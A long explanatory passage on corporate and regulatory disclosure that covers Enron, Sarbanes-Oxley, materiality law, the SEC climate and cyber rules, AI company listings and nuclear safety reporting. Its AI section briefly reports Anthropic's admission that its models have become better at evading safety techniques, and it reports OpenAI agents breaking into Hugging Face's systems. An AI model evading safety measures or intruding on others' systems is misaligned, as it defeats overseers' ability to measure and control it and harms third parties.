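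An expert could find warning signs in the filings. Enron used "mark-to-market" accounting, which let it record the expected profit from a long-term contract on the day it signed, so its reported profits depended heavily on its own forecasts. James Chanos, an investor who specialises in betting against overpriced shares, read Enron's annual report in late 2000 after seeing a newspaper article about this method. He calculated that Enron was earning only about 7% on its capital, probably less than that capital cost it. Enron also disclosed, in a footnote, deals with partnerships run by an unnamed "senior officer". Chanos told Congress that he and his colleagues read the footnote repeatedly and couldn't work out how the deals affected Enron's finances, but he still bet against the shares.

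The senior officer was Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, who made more than $30 million from the partnerships. Accounting rules at the time let Enron leave a separate entity's debts off its balance sheet if outsiders controlled the entity and supplied at least 3% of its capital. Enron left off the debts of one entity, Chewco, even though it failed that test.

Other entities, called the Raptors, were supposed to cover Enron's losses if its investments fell in value. Their main asset was Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. When its investments and its share price fell together, the Raptors couldn't pay. The Powers report, which Enron's board commissioned, found that these arrangements had kept almost $1 billion of losses out of Enron's accounts in little more than a year.

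Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew about many of these deals. The Powers report found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and Fastow partnership deals alone. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen could lose both kinds of income if it objected too strongly. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, challenged Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from its work for Enron.

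Analysts had less information but a similar conflict of interest. Many worked for banks that earned fees from Enron or hoped to, and most still recommended the shares in October 2001. The SEC also missed the problem. Senate committee staff found that the agency had not reviewed any Enron annual report after the one for 1997.

Enron shows that a skilled reader can find warning signs in a misleading report but can't work out everything it omits. Chanos could tell that the reported profits were poor for the amount of capital involved, but he couldn't calculate the losses that Enron had left out. The share price stayed high for months after he started selling the stock short.

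### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to accounting fraud. Until then, the accounting profession had largely policed itself, with big firms reviewing one another's work. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit public companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can punish them. The board inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years.

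The Act also dealt with the conflicts at Enron more directly. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and made independent board members responsible for hiring the auditor. It introduced the present system of executive certification. Managers must assess the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud, and at larger companies the auditor must examine those controls too. The SEC must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years.

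Inspectors of auditors can find problems that investors can't see by reading the audit opinion. PCAOB staff reported that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Almost all of those audits would have looked fine from outside. Inspectors partly choose audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A failed inspection doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong.

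*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) gives another reason not to rely on auditors alone. It examines who exposed frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed about 10% of the cases, the SEC 7% and employees 17%. These percentages exclude frauds that auditors prevented and errors they corrected before publication, but they suggest that people inside a company often know about a problem before anyone with an official duty to look for it.

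The extra checks cost money, and some companies left the public markets. The SEC cites research that found a jump in the number of companies that stopped filing reports after Sarbanes-Oxley. Many of these companies had poor prospects or were in financial distress, so compliance costs were only part of the reason.

### US rules in late 2026

The SEC is now trying to cut back much of this system. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, wants more companies to go public and notes that exchanges list about 4,700 companies today, down from roughly 7,800 in 1997. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what looks like a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for non-financial disclosure.

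In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones. They would still file annual reports and reports on major events. The public comment period closed in July. Also in May, the SEC proposed reserving its fullest disclosure requirements for companies whose publicly held shares are worth at least $2 billion, up from $700 million. About 81% of reporting companies would fall below the new threshold, and their auditors would not have to examine their internal controls.

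An SEC proposal of 13 November 2026 would cut executive pay disclosure. Companies would usually report the pay of two executives instead of five or more, and the threshold for disclosing perks would rise from $10,000 to $150,000. Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026) reports that if the SEC adopts both this proposal and the $2 billion threshold, the share of companies subject to the full pay rules would fall from about 51% to 19%.

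The SEC also wants to end shareholders' federal right to put proposals in the voting documents that companies send out. This would take away one way for investors to act on the information in the annual report, though it would not remove any of that information.

None of these proposals was final in late November. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to prepare their 2027 voting documents under the existing pay rules. A&O Shearman expects some final rules in early 2027 but doubts that all of the changes will survive the next presidential administration. Corso (2026), in *SEC Changes Quorum Requirements As Peirce Exits*, reports that the SEC has changed its rules so that it can act on a single commissioner's vote.

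### How much disclosure can the SEC safely cut?

The simplest argument for cutting quarterly reports is cost. According to the National Law Review, the SEC estimates that three quarterly reports cost an average company about $330,000 a year, compared with $132,000 for one half-yearly report, so switching would save $198,000. Mondaq's *SEC proposes optional semiannual reporting* puts the SEC's estimate of total benefits at $394 million a year. Dividing that by $198,000 implies that about 1,990 companies would switch, a third of those affected, although the SEC says it can't estimate the number.

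Some companies' quarterly figures are also of little use to investors. A biotechnology company with no sales may depend on the result of one drug trial, which it can publish in an event report. Quarterly deadlines may encourage short-term thinking too. In a survey of 400 executives that the SEC cites, 78% said they would sacrifice at least a little long-term value to make profits look smoother. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) found that when US companies had to start reporting more often, between 1950 and 1970, they invested considerably less.

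The claim that lighter rules would bring companies back to the stock market is weaker. One study the SEC cites estimated that regulatory costs explain only about 7% of the fall in the likelihood of companies going public after 2000. Companies can now raise large sums from private investors, which probably matters more.

However, a longer wait between reports gives well-informed investors more time to trade against everyone else. The SEC cites research by Robert Stoumbos showing that the information gap between investors grows steadily after each earnings announcement and shrinks at the next one. Another study found that when some investors could buy satellite images of retailers, the gap widened and the retailers' shares became harder to trade, with little sign that prices became accurate any sooner. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that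 groups representing investment advisers, financial planners and analysts oppose the half-yearly option for similar reasons.

Letting each company choose doesn't fully solve this. A company's report helps investors value its competitors and helps other firms plan, but the company gains nothing from these benefits. Managers may also prefer to delay reporting bad news. The SEC acknowledges both problems in its proposal and adds that auditors may be slower to find mistakes if they look at the books less often.

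Britain tried something similar when it began requiring quarterly updates in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017), in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, found that neither change had a clear effect on how much companies invested. Fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing quarterly updates by the end of 2015, and those that stopped tended to lose analyst coverage. The comparison is imperfect because British updates contained much less than a US quarterly report, but it suggests that the promised boost to investment and the damage to investors could both be modest.

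Cutting the auditor's examination of internal controls looks riskier. In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that small companies that were already exempt saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of these companies had weak controls that they didn't disclose, and failing to fix them cost an estimated $719 million in lost profits. The second estimate is less certain because the researchers had to work out which companies had hidden weaknesses. Larger companies might have fewer such weaknesses, but each one could cost investors much more.

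## Deciding what is material: the climate and cybersecurity rules

US securities law requires every company to disclose some items, but many disclosure duties apply only to facts that are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider them important. The company's managers and lawyers first decide what is material. The SEC or a court may review that judgement, sometimes years later.

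### How the Supreme Court defines materiality

The basic test of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five people on its ten-member board. When TSC asked its shareholders to approve a sale of its assets to National, one of them sued because the voting documents left out facts about National's influence. A lower court had said that a fact was material if a shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this would lead companies to bury shareholders in trivia, which critics also say about consumer disclosure. It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important because it would significantly change the "total mix" of available information.

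*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a maker of materials for steel furnaces, publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it was. Shareholders who sold after the first denial missed the higher price that the buyer later paid. Basic argued that merger talks don't matter to investors until the two sides have agreed on a price and structure. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and held that materiality depends on both the probability of an event and its size relative to the company. Suppose a share trades at $20 and a takeover would pay $46. Even a 10% chance of a takeover is worth

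0.10 × ($46 − $20) = $2.60 a share,

or 13% of the price, and most investors would want to know about it.

In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court considered how strong evidence of a danger has to be before it is material. Matrixx got about 70% of its sales from Zicam, a cold remedy. Doctors had told the company about at least ten users who lost their sense of smell, but it kept forecasting rapid growth. When investors sued, Matrixx said the reports couldn't be material because they weren't statistically significant, meaning they could easily have arisen by chance. The justices unanimously rejected that defence because doctors and drug regulators often act on weaker evidence, so investors may reasonably care about it too. The Court added that a handful of complaints isn't always material, and that it depends on who made them, what they contain and the circumstances.

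A fact can also be material even if the company has no duty to disclose it, a distinction that mattered in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016, a United Nations agency decided to cap the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020, but Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its offering documents. Its shares fell 41% in 2018 after it announced that customers were renting less storage space. An investor argued that Macquarie had broken an SEC rule requiring companies to discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their results.

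The Court distinguished half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave something out, from pure omissions, which are silence. Under the main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over half-truths but not over pure omissions, even when another rule required the company to speak. The SEC can still enforce that other rule. Investors have a stronger claim over a registration statement, because the 1933 law expressly covers required facts that the company left out.

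### Why a grave public risk can be immaterial

Suppose a chemical company has a 1% chance of an accident that would cause $10 billion of damage. If the company had to pay for all of it, the expected cost would be

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million.

Now suppose the company would pay only 2% of the damage, and neighbours, taxpayers and other businesses would bear the rest. Its expected cost is

0.01 × 0.02 × $10 billion = $2 million.

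If the company's annual profit is $1 billion, its expected loss has fallen from 10% of that profit to 0.2%. The accident is as likely and as destructive as before, but investors have little financial reason to care about it. The other $98 million of expected damage falls on people whose losses don't count toward materiality.

Companies often escape most of the cost of the harm they do. Victims may be unable to prove who caused the harm, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If this company were worth $500 million, its shareholders' expected loss from a $10 billion accident would be at most $5 million, even if the company were fully liable.

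Courts consider more than expected cost when they decide what is material. Investors may worry more about a small chance of ruin than about a likelier loss with the same expected cost. SEC staff warned in 1999 that companies can't assume an error in their accounts is immaterial just because it is below 5% of profit. An accident can also cost the company money by driving away customers or leading to new regulation. But in all of these cases, harm to the public counts only when it also hurts the company.

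After a disaster, investors may sue on the ground that the company played down the danger. *Event-Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation* (2023) argues that courts usually measure the damage wrongly in these cases. Suppose the company would bear the full $10 billion but had put the chance of an accident at 0.1% when the true figure was 1%. The false statement made the company look more valuable by

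(0.01 − 0.001) × $10 billion = $90 million.

When the accident happens, the company's value falls by about $10 billion. That fall is mostly due to the accident, yet courts tend to look at it when they should ask how much the false statement had raised the share price. On this view, suits brought after disasters can punish bad luck much more heavily than poor disclosure.

### The rise and retreat of the climate rule

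In 2010, the SEC told companies that existing rules could require them to discuss climate change. A company might have to report the effect of new emissions laws or international agreements, a fall in demand for polluting products, or physical damage from storms and floods. Each company still decided which of these were material to it, so investors couldn't easily compare companies.

The SEC adopted a much more detailed rule in March 2024. Companies would have had to describe material climate risks, how they managed them and how their boards oversaw that work. Larger companies would also have had to report their Scope 1 and Scope 2 greenhouse gas emissions if they were material. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, and Scope 2 emissions come from producing the energy the company buys. The SEC had proposed including Scope 3, which covers suppliers and customers, but dropped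 that requirement from the final version, as Corporate Compliance Insights' *SEC Moves to Formally Rescind Climate Reporting Rule* notes.

One part of the rule set fixed thresholds. A company would have had to itemise its costs from severe weather if they came to at least $100,000 and at least 1% of its pre-tax profit or loss. A company with a pre-tax profit of $50 million would therefore have had to report storm costs of $500,000, even if its managers thought investors would not care. For costs recorded on the balance sheet, the thresholds were $500,000 and 1% of shareholders' equity.

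None of this took effect. States and businesses sued. According to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026), the SEC suspended the rule on 4 April 2024 while the courts considered it. On 27 March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending it. The appeals court then put the case on hold until the agency decided what to do with the rule. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), proposed on 29 May, would repeal the whole rule.

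The repeal was not yet final on 31 August, when the SEC told the appeals court that it was still reviewing comments. Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) reports that the SEC had received more than 19,000 comments, most of them form letters. Until the SEC adopts a final repeal, the 2024 rule remains suspended and the 2010 guidance applies.

### Did the SEC go too far?

The SEC now says the 2024 rule exceeded the agency's legal powers, cost companies too much and required the same details from businesses with very different risks. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA, 2026), which brought one of the lawsuits, gives a fuller legal argument. Congress wrote the securities laws in the 1930s to protect investors, and has since considered climate disclosure bills without passing any. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress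 before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. The NCLA also thinks the rule's real purpose was to make companies cut their emissions.

Consumer and environmental groups want to keep the rule. In Common Dreams' *SEC Urged to End Trump Push to Eliminate Climate Disclosure Rules*, a director at Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says that climate risks clearly affect companies' prospects and that repeal would deprive investors of material information. Supporters also point out that many investors had asked for a common format. If each company chooses its own measure, a pension fund can't tell which of 500 companies has the most property in flood zones.

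The claim that the rule ignored investors is too broad, because the rule required most of its categories of information only if they were material (National Law Review, 2026). The objection is stronger against the 1% threshold for storm costs, which applied whether or not the costs were material. The claim that the rule went beyond what Congress authorised is harder to dismiss, since a rule can do so and still serve investors. But the 1933 law lets the SEC require information in the public interest "or" to protect investors, and the agency has long required details that Congress didn't list in the 1930s, such as the material costs of complying with environmental laws. No court has settled whether the SEC had the authority to issue the rule.

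The SEC also argues that investors can get climate information without a mandate by asking companies for it. Large funds can do this, but a company with bad news may refuse, and small shareholders have little influence. National Law Review's *SEC Climate Rule Rescission* (2026) warns that even with the rule repealed, anti-fraud law still covers misleading climate statements in securities filings, on websites and in sustainability reports. After *Macquarie*, though, that law does little about companies that stay silent.

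Since the rule never operated, nobody knows whether it would have improved share prices or investors' decisions.

### Double materiality in Europe

The European Union uses a broader test, called "double materiality". Under its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022, a company must report a sustainability issue if the issue could affect the company's finances or if the company has a significant effect on people or the environment.

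In the chemical company example, European reporting would cover the damage to neighbours even though the company expects to pay for very little of it. To judge a possible harm, the company considers how severe it would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could repair the damage and how likely it is. When the harm is to human rights, severity takes priority over likelihood, so a company can't leave out a severe harm just because it is unlikely.

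This fixes the gap in the investor test, but the people at risk may still be unable to act on what they read. The directive doesn't give anyone the power to stop the activity. The company is also the first to assess its own effects, which are harder to measure and audit than its sales.

In December 2025, EU negotiators also agreed to narrow the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. Dechert's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that some American companies must still comply with the directive or with California's emissions law, whatever the SEC does. California's law requires US companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion to report their emissions, whether or not investors would consider them important.

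### Four business days to report a hack

The SEC took a different approach to cybersecurity. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to file an event report within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

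The four days start when the company decides that the hack is material, which may be well after the hack itself. If managers discover a break-in on the first of the month and decide on a Monday two weeks later that it is material, the report is due that Friday. They must decide "without unreasonable delay", but the SEC set no fixed limit. The lack of a limit gives a company time to find out what the hackers took. It also lets managers who fear the publicity keep investigating for as long as they can justify it.

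A company can postpone its report if the US attorney general tells the SEC in writing that publication would seriously threaten national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The attorney general can extend it by another 30 days and, in extraordinary national security cases, by a further 60.

AT&T used this exception in 2024. It learned in April that hackers had copied records of calls and texts involving nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department twice approved a delay, and AT&T filed its report in July. The breach exposed information about tens of millions of people, but AT&T said it didn't expect a material effect on its finances.

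The short deadline can also help criminals. In November 2023, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the gang's attack. The rule wasn't yet in force, but the complaint showed how hackers could use it to pressure companies that refuse to pay. The SEC does let companies leave out technical details that would hinder their response.

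### Too many cautious filings

Some companies reported an incident before they had decided whether it was material. In January 2024, Microsoft used the new section of the event report to disclose that Russian state hackers had read some senior executives' emails. It said the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it hadn't yet worked out whether the attack would hurt its finances.

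Such filings make it harder for investors to identify serious attacks, because the same heading also covers attacks that turn out not to matter. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to keep the new section for incidents they had judged material. They could report other incidents voluntarily under a general heading for other events. He also reminded them that lost customers and reputational damage can make an incident material even when the immediate cost is small.

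Gerding's advice made the filings easier to interpret, but the company still judges which heading applies. A company that wants less attention can use the general heading, and outsiders usually won't have the facts to challenge that choice.

### The SolarWinds case

SolarWinds sold network management software to companies and government agencies. Hackers working for Russian intelligence added malicious code to one of its updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020, three years before the four-day rule took effect.

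In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. The SEC accused them of publicly claiming good security while employees privately warned of serious weaknesses. It also argued that the company broke a law on internal accounting controls by having poor passwords and access controls.

A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He held that accounting controls are about financial records and don't cover every part of a company's computer security. He also rejected the claims about SolarWinds' risk warnings and its first reports of the attack, partly because the company filed those reports while still learning what had happened. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was false. The SEC dropped that claim in November 2025, under an agreement that prevents it from suing again over the same conduct. It said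 that its decision to drop the claim didn't necessarily reflect its view of any other case.

The SEC had more success against some of SolarWinds' customers. In October 2024, four technology companies agreed to pay a total of about $7 million to settle charges that they had misled investors about the same hacking campaign. Unisys paid the largest penalty, $4 million. It had described hacking as something that might happen, although it already knew that intruders had stolen data from it. Because the companies settled, no court tested the SEC's argument, but the settlements suggest that a general warning won't protect a company that presents a known event as only a possibility.

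### AI companies on the stock market

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft went public long before they built advanced AI models. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share. OpenAI was still private in September, when Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named two law firms working on its listing.

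The SEC had a draft of Anthropic's registration statement months before investors could read the document. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted the draft confidentially, and it published the document on 26 October, 24 days before trading began. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor confirmed that the document is accurate.

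The risks Anthropic lists fill more than a quarter of its 335-page IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a model that doesn't follow its developers' intentions could undermine that work. Anthropic also admits that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, which could make their behaviour harder to measure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover the losses from a catastrophe.

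The company also cites past incidents. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* says the filing includes a September 2025 case in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in attacks on about 30 targets. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that it also mentions the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. After the Unisys settlement, Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to include both.

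These warnings are unusually frank for a company selling shares, but they are hard to use. Companies list every risk they can think of because a warning helps them defend against later lawsuits, so readers learn little from a long list about which dangers are most likely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the filing closely and thought Anthropic had still played down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

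Investors have little reason to ask for more disclosure about the risk of human extinction. Mowshowitz remarks that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. The same is true of every other investment. A 10% chance of extinction would take 10% off the expected value of Anthropic's shares, a supermarket's shares and a government bond, so it gives an investor no financial reason to prefer the supermarket. Extinction is an extreme case of the chemical company example, because almost all the harm falls on people other than the shareholders.

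Smaller disasters can affect the share price. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst describes AI safety as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower product launches and a loss of customers' trust. Investors have a clear interest in all of these effects, which reflect the harm an accident does to Anthropic but leave out most of the harm to everyone else.

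Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires such companies to report to shareholders on their public purpose at least every two years. An American company therefore has to answer part of Europe's broader question, but the duty to report is loose and runs only to shareholders. Public shareholders could do little with the information except sell their shares, because Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

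### Why an alarming test result may trigger nothing

Suppose a listed AI company finds in testing that its new, unreleased model can help people attack power grids. Merken and Scarcella report that such a company may have no clear duty to tell the public if there has been no data breach, consumer harm or effect on investors, and no industry-specific rule applies.

The list of events that a company must report to the SEC within four business days doesn't include dangerous test results. The cybersecurity item covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or the data in them. If a company's AI model broke into someone else's network, the rule would apply most clearly to the victim, and only if the victim was listed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The four-day rule didn't apply because neither company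 was listed at the time.

The result might still belong in the next quarterly or annual report, where companies must update their risk warnings and discuss known trends. That depends on whether it is material. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model creates a 1% chance of an attack costing $100 billion, and that the developer would pay 2% of the damage. Its expected cost is

0.01 × 0.02 × $100 billion = $20 million.

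Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so $20 million would be about 0.1% of it. Managers could reasonably decide that investors wouldn't care, even though the expected damage to the public is $980 million.

If the same test result also created a 20% chance that the company would have to cancel a product with $5 billion in sales, the expected loss of revenue would be $1 billion, or about 6% of the quarter's total. The result would then probably be material because of the threat to sales, even though the danger to the power grid is the same in both cases. Under *Matrixx*, managers also couldn't dismiss the finding just because it came from a few test runs.

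A company wouldn't have to disclose even a material result immediately. It could wait months for its next quarterly report, or longer if it chose half-yearly reports under the SEC's proposal. If managers wrongly left the result out, the SEC could act, but investors who sued would usually need to show that the omission made another statement misleading. Investors had more protection when Anthropic first sold its shares, because the 1933 law covers omissions from a registration statement.

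This gives companies a reason to say less about safety. A developer that tells investors it tests every model thoroughly and withholds dangerous ones may be telling a half-truth if it hides a bad result, while one that has never described its testing has said nothing that the omission would make misleading. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can also act against companies that misrepresent the safety of their products, and detailed promises would give it more statements to challenge.

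## Nuclear power: safety reports to a licensing authority

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reads a power company's reports to protect the people who live near its reactors, unlike investors, who read a company's reports to protect their money. Nobody in the United States may build or run a commercial reactor without an NRC licence, so applicants have a strong reason to answer the NRC's questions. In January 2022, the NRC denied Oklo's application to build a small reactor in Idaho because the company hadn't supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems.

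### From application to licence

In the traditional process, a company applies first for a permit to build a plant and later for a licence to run it. Each time, it submits a safety analysis report in which it describes the plant and argues that it can run the plant safely.

The preliminary report covers the site, the planned design and any research the company still has to finish. The final report, which usually runs to thousands of pages, covers the detailed design, the plant's operating limits and the company's emergency plans. An optional set of licensing rules that the NRC adopted in 2026 keeps both documents, under eCFR's *§ 53.1309 Contents of applications for construction permits; technical information* and *§ 53.1369 Contents of applications for operating licenses; technical information*.

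Much of the argument consists of calculations about accidents. For a conventional reactor, the company assumes that the largest pipe carrying cooling water breaks and that a piece of emergency equipment fails at the same time. It then calculates how hot the metal tubes around the fuel would get. If they would get hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C), the company has to change the design.

NRC engineers check that the application is complete and review it chapter by chapter against a published manual. They send the company written questions, repeat some of its calculations and explain their conclusions in a safety evaluation report.

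Everything the company tells the NRC must be complete and accurate in all material respects. Information is material if it could influence the NRC's experts, so a danger to the public counts even if it would cost shareholders nothing. In 1978, a federal appeals court ruled against Virginia Electric and Power, which hadn't told the regulator about evidence of a geological fault at its North Anna site. The court held that an omission could be a false statement even if the company didn't realise it was misleading anyone.

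The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, also reviews the application. In 1956, the committee warned that nobody yet knew enough to be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor proposed near Detroit, would be safe. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, approved construction anyway and at first kept the warning from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by giving the committee a permanent legal role and requiring it to publish its reports on applications. Fermi 1 had a partial meltdown in 1966.

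Finally, people the plant could affect can ask for a hearing before a panel that usually has one lawyer and two technical experts. They have to identify a specific flaw in the application, which often takes money and expert help. The NRC must hold a hearing on a construction permit even if nobody objects. If the application passes these reviews, the company gets its permit, but it must go through a similar process before it can operate the plant.

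This arrangement could leave a company with a finished plant and no licence to run it. In 1989, the NRC added other routes, described in its *Early site permits, standard design certifications, and combined licenses*. A company can now get approval for a site before choosing a reactor, use a design the NRC has already certified, or apply for a single licence to build and operate a plant.

### Keeping the safety report true

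A reactor can run for 60 years or more, and its owner will replace equipment and change procedures many times. The owner must update the reactor's final safety analysis report at least every two years.

A company that runs a nuclear plant doesn't need permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for every change. It has to check each change against eight tests, such as whether the change would make an accident more than minimally more likely or create a new kind of accident. If a change fails any of them, the company must ask the NRC first. Otherwise it can go ahead, but it must keep a written record of its reasoning and send the NRC a summary within two years.

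The company therefore makes the first judgement, much as a listed company decides what is material. Southern California Edison used this rule when it installed new steam generators at its San Onofre plant. In January 2012, a tube in one of them leaked after less than a year of use, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that NRC staff had missed chances to question Edison's reasoning. A full review might still have missed the problem, because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the forces on the tubes.

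Companies can also stop following their own reports. In the early 1990s, George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, realised that staff routinely moved all of one reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, although the safety report treated this as an unusual event. This had gone on for years, and NRC staff had known about it. After *Time* magazine published his story in 1996, the NRC began checking how well other plants matched their reports.

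### Reporting what goes wrong

Operators also have to report particular events and defects.

| Report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency notification | The plant declares an emergency | One hour, by phone |
| Other prompt notification | A listed event, such as an unplanned shutdown or the loss of a safety system | Four or eight hours, depending on the event |
| Licensee event report | A listed abnormal event | 60 days after discovery |
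| Defect report | A company learns of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | Two days for the first notice, 30 days for the written one |

The phone calls help the NRC respond to an emergency, while the licensee event report is mainly for learning. In it, the operator explains what happened and why, how dangerous it could have been, and what the company will do about it. The operator must also list similar earlier events at the plant.

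eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* gives a nuclear operator 60 days to report an event after discovering it. The operator has less room to delay than a company reporting a hack to the SEC, because the regulation lists the events it must report. The operator can still fail to look for a problem or recognise one.

The defect rule, known as Part 21, also covers suppliers. If a valve maker finds a fault in one batch, it has to tell the NRC or the plants that bought the valves, and a director who knowingly fails to report it can face a personal fine. Event reports sometimes describe such defects too. The NRC's *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance* lists these reports but warns that the NRC hasn't verified that the problems they describe meet the legal definition of a defect.

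Most event reports are public, so outsiders can study them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group often critical of the NRC, used a standard set of questions to judge how plant owners had responded to incidents. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, it credited some owners with acting on problems that had occurred at other plants, and counted Oconee, Oyster Creek and Surry among the best performers.

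Reporting takes up engineers' time, and the NRC has eased the requirements before. Since 2001, operators have had 60 days instead of 30 to write an event report, and eight hours instead of four to phone in some events. NRC (2003) describes a staff recommendation to give sites that store used fuel the same extra time.

### Inspectors with offices at the plant

The NRC began placing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s. Most plants now have at least two, who work there full-time. They can go almost anywhere without notice, and the company isn't allowed to warn its staff that an inspector is coming. The NRC normally moves them after seven years so that they don't get too close to the people they inspect, a worry that also arises with on-site bank examiners.

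Since April 2000, the NRC has published a colour rating for each inspection finding and for measures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Green is the best rating, followed by white, yellow and red. For many findings, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the chance of damage to the reactor core in a year:

- Green: less than 1 in 1,000,000
- White: between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000
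- Yellow: between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000
- Red: more than 1 in 10,000

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broken pump raises the risk of core damage by 5 in 100,000 a year for as long as it stays broken. If the company finds the fault after 36.5 days, a tenth of a year, the increase is

0.00005 × 0.1 = 0.000005,

or 5 in 1,000,000, and the finding is white. If the fault goes unnoticed for a whole year, the increase is 5 in 100,000 and the finding is yellow. This rewards a company for finding faults quickly.

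People living near a plant can understand the colour ratings without engineering knowledge, and the NRC acts on them. Worse ratings bring more inspections, then demands for a recovery plan, and eventually an order to shut down.

### Davis-Besse in 1977: a warning that didn't travel

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and cooling water began escaping from the reactor. The operators relied on a gauge that measured the water in a tank connected to the reactor, but steam forming elsewhere was pushing water up into that tank. So they thought the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes, they found the open valve and stopped the leak. The reactor was at only 9% power, and the fuel was undamaged.

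Babcock & Wilcox had designed the reactor. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company, warned in a memo that the same mistake at higher power could damage the fuel. He wanted the company to tell every plant using its reactors to keep the emergency pumps on. A colleague asked whether this would cause other problems, nobody settled the question, and the instructions didn't go out. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months trying to get his agency to look harder at Davis-Besse. He finally took his concerns to two of the NRC's commissioners in March 1979.

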